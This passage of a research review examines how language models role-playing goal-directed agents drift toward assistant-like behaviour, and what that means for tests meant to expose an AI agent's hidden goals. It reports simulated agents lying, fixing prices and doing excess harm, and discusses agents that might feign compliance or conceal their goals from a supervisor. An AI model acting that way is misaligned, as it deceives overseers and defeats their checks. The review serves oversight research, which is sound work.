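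With Qwen3-8B, a text-generation method that strengthens the immoral parts of a character's profile more than doubled immoral characters' faithfulness scores, from 6.39 to 14.38. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer nice characters, since such a preference should have lowered the scores.

Firmer instructions to stay in character did much less. With the same model, they raised the immoral characters' average score across all measures only from 18.88 to 19.70 and lowered the moral characters' from 24.88 to 23.33. Together with the earlier results for framing and reasoning, this suggests that rewording the prompt is a weak remedy.

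### What the characters choose to do

A goal-discriminating test depends on what an agent does, whereas a portrayal score mixes actions with voice and manner. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Moral RolePlay in *RoleCDE* and assess decisions instead. They had 17 models play people such as a trade compliance officer and choose between an option that served the role's values and one that served general ethical values. Twelve models chose the ethical option more often. The share of cases in which a model chose the role's option ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Making the dilemmas harder changed little.

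Lai and colleagues regard this as a failure to act on the role's values, but the models may have accurately portrayed how such people would act. The researchers had GPT-4o write the role's values and required them to oppose the ethical ones. In one scenario, the compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor breach when reporting it could delay an urgent shipment. Many real compliance officers would report it. To count that choice as leakage, we would need to know what such people do, or at least what the model would choose without the role.

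In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the second of these comparisons. They stopped forty stories partway through and had a model play the main characters from there. At each important decision, they ran the model again with the character's personality and motives removed, leaving only a name, a location and memories of events. They used six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Moral RolePlay used models from 2025. A judge placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line (for example, through force, threats, theft or deception).

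In about three quarters of the decisions, the model without the persona chose an action the persona would have accepted. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted, in a direction that fit its profile, in only 7% to 18% of decisions, depending on the model. A simulated agent can therefore appear to follow its goal even when the goal has had very little effect on its actions.

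When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 80% of the time. Without the persona, the model still crossed the line at 66% of the same points, presumably because the situation encouraged it. That is far above the 5% default in the previous section's example, so a model's default inside a story may not be as well behaved as the assistant in a chat. Zhang and colleagues treat the probability of an action as how strongly the persona calls for it multiplied by how willing the model is to produce it, much like the multiplying version of leakage in the previous section, and in these stories the models were far from completely unwilling.

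When the persona called for crossing a line, the top step of the scale, the character did something milder in 20% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sets a ceiling on how far a character will go, but any miss at the top step has to be milder. When the persona called for yielding, the bottom step, the character missed 33% of the time, always by being more forceful. Some of the apparent caution may therefore be ordinary error that could only go in one direction. Overall, the model still leaned somewhat towards caution, with its default weaker than the persona's call at about one decision in six and stronger at one in ten.

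The scale also gives threats and deception the same rating. If a model replaced a scheme with a shouting match full of threats, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with Maeve, the judge could still record that the character had done wrong as the persona required. The 80% figure could therefore include many cases in which threats replaced deception.

Signs of homogenization are easier to see in the stories as a whole. The human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but only 7 of the 240 simulated continuations ended with a goal achieved. Most often, the characters kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited. By the end, the simulated stories also differed less from one another in mood than the originals did. Leakage may not be the whole explanation. Authors resolve conflicts partly because readers want endings. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran the world around the characters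 in every simulation, which could have made the stories more alike.

Asking a simulated agent about its goal may not reveal how it will act. Zhang and colleagues interviewed their characters during the stories, and across the characters, interview scores hardly predicted how often the persona changed the decision, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09 depending on the model. One character, Isolde Varne, affirmed every time that her supremacy came before any moral restraint, and she got a perfect score for her traits. Yet at a decision where her persona called for force, she backed down, as the model did without her persona.

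### Characters that fade in a long conversation

A model may also start in character and lose the character later. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, with seven models and eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or asked for ordinary things, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

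The researchers asked all the test questions at each of ten points in every dialogue, from before the first round to after the last, because generating a new long dialogue for each question would have taken too much compute. They did the same with no character assigned, to measure the model's default behaviour at the same length.

The models played their characters less faithfully as both kinds of dialogue went on, especially when the user asked for ordinary help. Their measured personality traits moved away from the character's and towards the default's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used a program that finds combinations of words typical of one set of texts and not another. By the end of the dialogues, it found 41% fewer combinations that distinguished a character's replies from the default ones. So the models were drifting back towards their default behaviour. In the mixture model,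 this means that λ increases as the conversation goes on.

The assistant's caution returned as well. The characters at first complied with harmful requests more often than the default did, but their refusal rate rose towards the default's. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, first answered a question about killing someone painfully in character, but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, the characters also started out refusing *harmless* requests more often than the default, and these refusals increased further, which a simple drift to the default doesn't explain.

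Larger models kept their characters better, though even the largest partly lost them. Zhang and colleagues found that interview scores did not typically decline, with averages staying between 87 and 96 out of 100. Their models were newer and their simulations much shorter, with a median of 18 rounds. Story events, unlike a request for shortbread, also give the model repeated cues about which character it is playing. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences matters most.

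The warehouse simulation is closer to the dialogues with ordinary requests. A purchasing agent mostly compares prices and answers emails, and little of that would remind the model that the agent wants good marks. If simulated agents with assigned goals fade as these fictional characters did, a test late in a long simulation would come when agents A and B both behave most like the assistant. The observer could start the simulation shortly before the test, but that would leave out any earlier events that affect how the real agent behaves.

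## Experiments in which the model is assigned a goal

A novel gives a model much more than a goal, because its characters have a past, a way of speaking and a plot to act in. Other experiments assign only an aim or a disposition, often in a sentence or two, and mostly record what the model then does. These experiments are closer to a goal-discriminating test, but they have no record of a real agent with the same goal in the same situation. So to judge whether two simulated agents differ as much as they should, we have to compare them with something else, such as the best strategy for each goal.

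### Philanthropists and equities traders

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, play two games from behavioural economics. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn $5 each if both cooperate and $3 each if both defect, but if only one defects, that player earns $7 and the other gets nothing. The model played six-round matches against a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, or copied the model's previous choice after opening with either move. In the dictator game, the model alone decided how to share a sum of money with its partner.

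Each prompt began with a role, except in a no-role control. One competitive role was "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain", and one altruistic role was "a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others". The other control prompts called the model a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment. The rest of the prompt explained the game, using neutral labels for the two choices, and told the model to act consistently with its role. The table gives average cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1.

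| Assigned disposition | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The groups ranked in the expected order in both games, but the gaps between them were narrow in the prisoner's dilemma. Phelps and Russell had expected competitive players to defect nearly always and altruistic players to cooperate nearly always, whatever their partner did. The two groups' cooperation rates would then have differed by close to 1, but they differed by 0.33.

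The selfish players are harder to judge, because cooperating can earn them more money. A player that cared only about money and knew its partner's strategy would never cooperate with a partner that always makes the same choice. With a partner that copies its last move, it would cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth. Over the four partners, this player would cooperate in 42% of rounds, and the simulated selfish players cooperated in 41%. The match is probably a coincidence, because two of the three versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated than with one that always defected, while the ideal player would never cooperate with either. Still, a cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether a simulated agent is too nice.

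Competitive players give a cleaner estimate. If their goal implies no cooperation and the control group shows the assistant's default, the mixture model from the theory section gives a leakage weight of about 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma (0.34 / 0.56) and 0.2 in the dictator game (0.03 / 0.18). These figures would mean that leakage varies between tests, but lack of skill could also produce them. A model that sometimes confuses the two choices will cooperate at a rate closer to 0.5, and the default of 0.56 is too close to 0.5 to tell the two explanations apart. The prompts also told every player that the object was to earn money, so the philanthropist and the trader shared a goal.

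Phelps and Russell excluded games in which the model refused to play or gave an invalid choice. Judging by the number of games they planned, about 14% of the prisoner's dilemma games are missing for the competitive group, 4% for the cooperative group and 15% for the control group. The control group's figure suggests that the competitive group's missing games are not explained by the model refusing unpleasant roles.

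### Pacifists and sociopaths in a wargame

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) found no detectable difference where there should have been a very large one. They used a wargame in which players decide how their side should respond to a crisis, in this case a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They had 214 national security experts play it in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six playing the same game. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, ranging from holding fire at all costs to firing on the vessels.

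In one variation, the prompt described every player on a team as either a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". The teams' actions did not differ significantly between the two descriptions in either move, for any of the three models. With 80 simulated games per configuration, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but a real team of pacifists should act very differently from a team of sociopaths.

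These results show homogenization but little sign of sanitization. The simulated teams were not especially mild, and GPT-4o's teams chose more aggressive actions than the human experts when the simulated discussions were longer. The discussions do resemble an assistant's habits, though. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call the result a "farcical harmony". However, a single model wrote all six players' lines, and the players might have differed more if a model had played each one separately.

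The models did respond to aims presented as orders, although descriptions of the players' temperament had no detectable effect. Every team's briefing normally said that the President's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Leaving out these priorities changed the teams' choices in the first move. GPT-3.5, for example, fired on the Chinese vessels more often with the priorities than without them, despite the instruction to avoid escalation.

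### Knowing the role without acting on it

An observer can ask a simulator what an agent would do or have it act as the agent. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether the answers and the actions agree, using personas instead of goals. In their version of the trust game, the model gets $10 and decides how many whole dollars to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. They first asked each model how much people with various traits would send, and then had it play the roles of 50 people with those traits.

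Agreement between the predicted and simulated rankings depended heavily on the model. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the typical trait scored 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. For openness to experience, all three models ranked people in the same order both times, but the share of the variation in dollars sent that openness accounted for differed by more than 50 percentage points between prediction and play. For the warehouse observer, asking a model how agents A and B would differ may therefore give a very different separation from simulating them. The trust-game results don't show which answer is closer to the truth, since nobody compared either with real people.

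A simulated agent may also take on values that its prompt never mentions. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-round game in which three players talk and then choose whether to cooperate or defect. The default player's prompt described it as "a competitive game player" and mentioned no values. The benevolent player's goal was to win, but it also valued cooperation and the well-being of others. The malicious player valued neither and was to win "by any means necessary", lying if it had to.

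Before and after the games, the players answered yes/no questions about 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the default player's answers resembled the benevolent player's, and the malicious player's differed from both. The model had made the player kind when the prompt left its character unspecified. If the same happens with candidate goals, a prompt that says only "keep costs down" will produce an agent that keeps costs down but also has an assistant's scruples, whether or not the real agent has any.

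But these scruples could weaken. Playing against the benevolent and malicious players raised the default Llama 3.3 70B player's agreement with statements of four antisocial traits by 31 to 38 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement fell for three of the four traits, and gpt-oss-120b's hardly changed. The default player therefore sometimes drifted away from the assistant persona, whereas the fictional characters in the previous section drifted towards it over long conversations. Chang and colleagues measured these shifts in what the players said about themselves, however, not in what they did.

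*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines actions in everyday errands. Each prompt describes a person through hundreds of attributes, then gives the model a job in which one or more of those attributes should affect the outcome, without pointing out which. For instance, the model might have to order lunch as a vegan. In one task, it has to choose apps for the home screen of a new device as a person who distrusts social media. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models available, used the interface without trouble but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, which did worse on the benchmark overall, chose encrypted notes and a weather app that asked for few permissions.

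The models may have chosen the most popular apps because they missed one attribute among hundreds, which would be a failure of attention rather than leakage. An assistant has no obvious liking for social media. The result does resemble leakage in that the models did the task competently but not as the simulated person would have. Huang and colleagues also argue that training for helpfulness and problem-solving works against simulating people with limits, as when a simulated schoolchild solves formal algebra.

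### Agents that do pursue their goals

The same benchmark also provides some of the best evidence that models can act on assigned dispositions. Gemini 3.8 Flash met every requirement in 84.7% of its 2,460 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra in 82.1%. The failure on the app task was therefore not typical. Models also did relatively well on values and attitudes to risk, which are closer to goals than a taste in food or sport is. In both categories, the typical model passed more than 70% of tasks in every format, from questionnaires to desktop software.

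Success was less reliable when Huang and colleagues kept the person and the errand the same but changed the format. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% of 140 matched scenarios in each of four formats, but it passed only 64% in all four. Of the scenarios it passed in questionnaire form, it failed 14% when it had to operate a desktop program. Checking a simulated agent only with a questionnaire would miss those failures.

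*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested four models as portfolio managers at an imaginary fund, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents bought and sold stocks that served one goal or the other. In some runs, they also received news articles and emails from stakeholders arguing for the competing goal, but never a direct order to switch.

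The researchers measured drift as how much less of the budget went to stocks serving the assigned goal under pressure than without it. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 by the end, and agents told to minimise emissions by 0.25 to 0.37. A drift of 0.93 means that, on average, the agent put at least 93% of its money into profit-serving stocks without pressure and at most 7% under pressure. So the goal controlled that agent's behaviour almost completely when nobody argued against it.

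A firmer prompt nearly eliminated this drift. It described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed the agent to spend its whole budget on that goal and ignore emissions. In the previous section, stronger wording did little to improve simulations of immoral characters, so its effect may depend on the role. Fund management is a legitimate job, and the worst thing the prompt required was indifference to emissions.

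In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then switch back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though it was sometimes slow to sell old ones. The other three models drifted substantially, mostly by failing to sell. The drift seems to come partly from models copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with meaningless sentences, the more nonsense the models had seen, the more often they continued it. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, but it offers an explanation of drift that doesn't involve the assistant persona.

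Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was told to maximise profit in a simulated business, and it fixed prices and lied in negotiations. Sanitization should have prevented this, so the assistant's honesty evidently doesn't set a firm limit on what a simulated agent will do. But the experiment tested only one goal, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from that goal. Measuring that would require running the same business with an agent that has another goal, such as keeping its customers for ten years, and checking whether that agent lies less.

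Criminal roles are a severe test because they openly conflict with the assistant's training. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a criminal identity and an objective, such as theft or kidnapping, in a text-based world with guards and police, and told them it was a sandbox simulation. All eight could carry out multi-step criminal plans, and they often did more harm than the crime required. Theft, for example, requires no violence or damage, so any run in which the thief used force counted as excessive.

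This excess harm is an error in the opposite direction from sanitization. Every model received the same roles, so differences in excess harm between models come from the simulator and not from the goal. An observer who used only one simulator might mistake its tendency toward violence for a property of thieves. But excess harm here means harm beyond what the crime required, and real thieves sometimes do that too. To say that the simulated thieves were too violent, one would need to know how often real thieves do excess harm.

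The simulated criminals in *VirtualCrime* showed plenty of deception and coordination. These were rated their most sophisticated behaviour, above technical skill, though the raters were two of the eight models themselves. This counts against the idea, raised by the villain experiments, that safety training makes a model replace scheming with open aggression.

### Why the results diverge

High stakes alone don't explain the pattern, since GPT-3.5 held back more in a game about a few dollars than newer models did in a simulated kidnapping. Whether the model treats the harm as real may matter more than the stakes inside the story, and *VirtualCrime* told its models that the harm was not real. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the same scene with and without such a disclaimer. If it is right, a realistic test would produce more leakage than one the model recognises as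 a game. Making a scene more convincing, in order to see how a simulated agent would behave in a real warehouse, may then also make the model more careful and the simulation less accurate.

A second factor is whether the goal looks like a legitimate task. Models readily pursued goals that people give assistants, such as running a business or managing a fund. The trading experiment shows how the assistant's own values can undermine such a goal. Arike and colleagues found that messages were best at diverting the agent when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. For example, an email saying the agent could help pension funds by seeking profit worked better than a blunt demand. A real agent trained to reduce emissions might give no weight to pension funds.

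The trading agents also abandoned the goal of profit more readily than the goal of lower emissions. This result comes about as close as any in these experiments to showing that leakage varies between goals. But Arike and colleagues say the asymmetry could come from the models' own preferences or from subtle differences between the two sets of messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four models tested, wrote both sets.

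Newer models generally follow roles better, but the improvement depends on the task. Phelps and Russell tested three versions of GPT-3.5 and found that the last, released in November 2023, played altruists who cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. The altruists played by earlier versions became less generous when their partner defected. In *AgentPersonaBench*, three successive Claude models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, scored almost the same when a task tested one trait (84.4%, 85.4% and 85.0%). When a task tested several traits at once, they scored 63.9%, 64.7% and 80.9%, so the improvement was in portraying traits together. The wargame used models that are now old, and current models may not play pacifists and sociopaths so similarly.

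It also matters whether the prompt names the harm. Chang and colleagues' malicious prompt explicitly mentioned lying and deception, and the malicious player's answers differed clearly from the others'. In the wargame, the description "aggressive sociopath" made no difference. The malicious prompt may have had more effect because it described what to do rather than what the player was like, although the models and measures also differed.

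Naming the harm in the prompt is a serious drawback in a goal-discriminating test. The observer wants to know whether an agent that wants good marks will lie to get them. If the prompt includes "lie if necessary", the simulation can't show this, because the agent has already been told to lie. The business simulation is more useful in this respect, because the goal was profit and the model came up with price-fixing as a way to get it.

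### Obedience as a form of leakage

Even the business simulation is hard to count as a success, because developers train assistants to be good at pursuing the goals users give them. A model that pursues profit relentlessly when prompted with "your goal is to maximise profit" is doing what a good assistant does with any instruction. Its ruthlessness may show diligence, and reveal little about how an agent that had come to want profit would behave.

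Obedience to an assigned goal also counts as leakage under the definition used here, because a disposition of the assistant is shaping the simulated agent's behaviour. Sanitization, through the assistant's honesty and harmlessness, makes agents with different goals look alike, whereas obedience can make them look more different than real agents with those goals would be. Each simulated agent treats its goal as an order and applies it everywhere, while a real agent may hold its goal weakly, alongside several others.

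Suppose an agent that wants low costs corrects the overstated warehouse report 90% of the time. A real agent that wants good marks, but has some honesty left over from training, corrects it 40% of the time. The simulator treats "get good marks" as an order and corrects the report in only 5% of runs. If an observer starts with even odds between the two goals and sees the real agent correct the report, the simulation puts the probability that the agent wants low costs at 0.95, when it should be 0.69. The simulator's obedience makes good behaviour count for too much as evidence, so the observer may clear an agent that deserves more suspicion. This is the opposite of the error in the theory section, where a well-behaved assistant made good behaviour count for too little.

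An obedient agent and an agent with a goal of its own should also react differently to a change of orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably switched from profit back to emissions, which is impressive instruction-following, but its prompt had told it to switch. An agent that wanted profit for its own sake might well refuse, or pretend to switch, and we can't tell from the simulation how likely that is. The two kinds of agent should also differ in how open they are about their goals. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end what goal they were following, the answers tended to match how far each model had drifted. An agent following orders has little reason to hide them, but one that wants good marks from its supervisor might have a strong reason to conceal its goal.

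Some results are hard to explain by obedience alone. The criminals in *VirtualCrime* did more harm than their objective required, which an agent that only wanted to complete the objective would have had no reason to do. But they may have been obeying the *role* by acting as violently as they thought a criminal should. In that case, the model would still be following instructions, and we would learn little about the goal from the extra harm.

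*AgentPersonaBench* is better evidence that a model can do more than follow orders. Its prompts describe each person's traits but never tell the model to act on any particular one, and the best models still act on the right trait more than four times out of five. Most of those traits are harmless, though, and acting on them, such as by choosing a vegan lunch, doesn't conflict with the assistant persona. A closer test for the warehouse observer would mention in passing, among hundreds of other facts about the agent, that it cares about its marks, and then check whether it leaves the overstated figure uncorrected.

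## Comparisons with human populations and real users

The experiments with assigned goals had no record of a real agent to compare with the simulations. Such records exist for people, thousands of whom have filled in personality questionnaires, played games for money or typed requests to chatbots. Researchers can have a model play similar people in the same situation and measure how far its behaviour differs from theirs. The results show how well differences between descriptions carry over into simulated behaviour, which matters because a test meant to tell goals apart weakens as the differences in behaviour shrink. These results all concern people, so applying them to candidate goals requires an inference.

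### Simulated people who bunch together

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play 1,144 invented people, each with a profile of 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The simulated people filled in a 44-question personality questionnaire, rated 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale, and introduced themselves in free text. People with very different profiles gave similar responses, so the simulated population clustered more tightly than a real one would. The researchers call this *persona collapse*.

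They compared the simulated people's personality answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States, treating each person's 44 answers as a point in space. To measure coverage, they drew a sphere around each real person that reached that person's near neighbours, then counted how many spheres contained a simulated person. They also measured clustering, on which 0.5 means random scatter and values near 1 mean tight clumps, and complexity, which is an estimate of the number of independent directions in which people vary.

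| | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama further trained on literary characters, gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time, so training specifically for role-play made the collapse worse. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, seems fine on measures of clustering and complexity, but hardly any of its simulated people resembled a real one. Simulating more people didn't close the gap between simulated and real people for any model.

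Part of the clustering may come from the profiles, in which the researchers rated each of five personality traits as low, neutral or high. A model that took these levels literally would sort people into at most 243 groups ($3^5$) and its answers would vary in about five directions, and seven of the eight models had a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B's answers also split into clusters when it received the profiles of the 2,058 real participants.

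The models also exaggerated the traits named in the profiles. In the five models that followed the assigned levels most closely, simulated people assigned "high" and "low" levels differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations on the average trait. Xiao and colleagues compare this with personality research, where a difference of 2 between groups counts as huge. That comparison is harsh, because such groups are not usually selected for the trait itself. If real people were sorted into thirds by their own scores, and the scores followed a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4, which is still far less than the models' differences.

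A simulated population can therefore be too uniform overall and too extreme on whatever the prompt states outright, and a prompt for a candidate goal usually states the goal. The simulated agents may differ too much on tests that bear directly on the goal, as with the obedient agents of the previous section, and may not differ at all on tests less directly linked to it. In the moral scenarios, the political ideology assigned to a simulated person explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these scenarios, so we don't know the right figure, but it would be surprising if politics made so little difference among real people.

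### Choosing alike when the aim is to differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. One group of people could give any valid answer. A second group earned a bonus for matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third earned one for giving a different answer. The models received equivalent instructions, without the money. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

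| | Any answer | Aim to match | Aim to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The researchers then gave 14 of the models profiles that listed the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. The profiles moved the models' choices closer to the human pattern, but when the aim was to differ, copies of a model playing different people still matched significantly more often than people did.

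The models could list up to 100 valid answers to a question, and they often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure. When the researchers had them write out such a list and then choose from it at random, two copies of a model matched only 12% of the time. When trying to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, while two copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time.

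The result is less worrying for simulated goals than it looks, because nothing in the profile of a 40-year-old nurse determines which city she would name. Real people differ partly because of things the profile leaves out, such as where they grew up, so a model given only five facts has little to base a different choice on. In a goal-discriminating test, by contrast, the observer chooses a situation where the stated goals should lead to different actions. The experiment does show that adding a description may not change a model's choice, and that a model can describe a strategy in its written reasoning and then not follow it.

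### Agents that sound different

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) found that personas did affect the models' behavior. They simulated a social network whose members were played by five language models. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each prompt included the agent's name, its self-written description and up to five of its old posts. They rotated the personas among the models to separate the persona's effect from the model's.

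From the words of a single post or comment, a simple classifier identified the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance, and the right model out of five in 92%. The two rates are hard to compare because there were far more personas than models. A more direct comparison is to take all the text one model wrote as one persona and find the most similar text from any other pairing of model and persona. In 92% of cases, the closest match came from the same model playing a different persona, not from another model playing the same one.

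The model also mattered more than the persona for how other agents responded. With four models in the network, the model behind an agent accounted for 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona for 5.6%. On held-out data, the persona had no predictive value. An observer who simulated the warehouse agent that wants low costs with one model and the agent that wants good marks with another might therefore mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the goals.

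These findings can be compatible with persona collapse, because agents may sound different and still make the same choices. Suppose the two simulated warehouse agents both correct the overstated report, but one writes about unit prices and the other about how the supervisor will read the figures. A classifier could tell their emails apart every time, even though they don't differ in whether they correct the report. The total variation distance between two agents' full transcripts is always at least as large as the distance for any single act recorded in them. The distance between transcripts therefore limits how much the agents' recorded behaviour can differ, but that behaviour may not differ at all.

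In Xiao and colleagues' results, differences between personas accounted for 51% of the variation in the style of Qwen3-4B's self-introductions, the highest share of any model. But in the moral scenarios, the same personas effectively used only 1.2 of the five possible answers, the lowest number of any model. The classifier's success with the Moltbook personas may be partly due to copying, since the prompts contained the agents' own posts, and a model can reuse their topics and vocabulary without acting on the agents' priorities.

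In their review of social simulation, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that varied profiles at the start don't show that behaviour will vary later. They add that researchers should test for convergence caused by alignment training instead of assuming it. For the warehouse observer, comparing the actions taken under each goal is a much better test than reading the transcripts for a convincing voice.

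### Why assistants make poor users

Users often say no more than they need to, reveal what they want bit by bit and leave without saying goodbye, while developers train assistants to write complete and well-organised replies. These nearly opposite habits explain the assistant bias that Jeong and colleagues found. The next section describes their method for countering it, which uses a direction inside the model that represents the user's role.

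*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports that assistant models prompted to play users slipped out of that role. In one test, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user who needed help wouldn't know, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Prompted assistants also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real user had, although their instructions told them how.

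The researchers instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to act as a user. They took WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 384,000. GPT-4o summarised what each user was trying to achieve, without the details. The researchers then trained a base model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the user ended the conversation.

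In the test with the multiple-choice question, UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role 94% of the time. Its opening messages had about the same variety of words as real users' (94.6% against 94.0% on the researchers' measure, with GPT-4o at 74.4%). Training from a base model worked better than training from an assistant. Before this training, however, the base model was worse at predicting users' messages than the assistant version of the same model, perhaps because it had no practice with the chat format.

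GPT-4o's score as an assistant depended on which model played the user. On 65 maths and programming tasks that it had to solve by talking to a user, it scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they report no trial with real people on those tasks. UserLM-8b also added extra requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, much more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%), so it may have made some tasks harder than a real user would.

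*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the service more favourably. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, likewise describe simulated users as cooperative and homogeneous, and propose generating more realistic personas as a remedy.

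This affects tests meant to tell goals apart even when the agent is simulated perfectly, because many tests need other people. If the agent that wants good marks overstates the savings, the test may depend on whether the supervisor asks a second question. A simulated supervisor who thanks the agent and moves on never puts it in a position where it has to lie. The simulated supervisor would then make the agents with the two goals look more alike than they are.

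### Testing simulated users on real people

A simulated user that looks realistic might still be useless in practice. To test this, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant in setups that differed only in the simulated user. One simulated user was a model prompted to play a person, and another was the same model after training on WildChat users. The researchers then had 283 people work on pieces of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

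The assistant trained with the role-playing user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulated user. With people, however, it won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the WildChat user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user. Testing with people is a stronger check than comparing the style of messages, because it measures whether conclusions from the simulation hold outside it.

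Better prompting helped somewhat. On a benchmark made from real conversations, the assistant trained with the plainest role-playing user beat the original 55.4% of the time. Adding persona descriptions, such as an instruction to be impatient, raised this to 61.3%, and using a simulated user trained on real users' messages raised it to 68.4%. Larger role-playing models produced no significant gain, while a larger trained user raised the figure to 75.0%. The benchmark and the trained user both drew on WildChat, which may have favoured that user. The people in the study never tried the assistant trained with personas.

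Unlike UserLM-8b, the trained user model in this experiment started as an assistant. A base model may be the better starting point, but enough human data can evidently overcome much of an assistant's training. *HUMANLM* (2026) instead trains a model on users' underlying states. In a live trial with 111 participants, its responses were the most similar to those of real users among the methods compared.

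### Four possible causes of lost variety

It is tempting to blame all of this on the assistant persona, but variety can disappear at several points:

- *Pretraining:* a model that has read about thousands of accountants may predict a typical one whenever a prompt says only "accountant".
- *Preference training:* people who compare replies tend to favour familiar ones, so training on their choices rewards the familiar.
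- *Safety training:* if only one course of action is acceptable, every character may take it.
- *Sampling:* the program that turns the model's probabilities into words may select the likeliest option too often.

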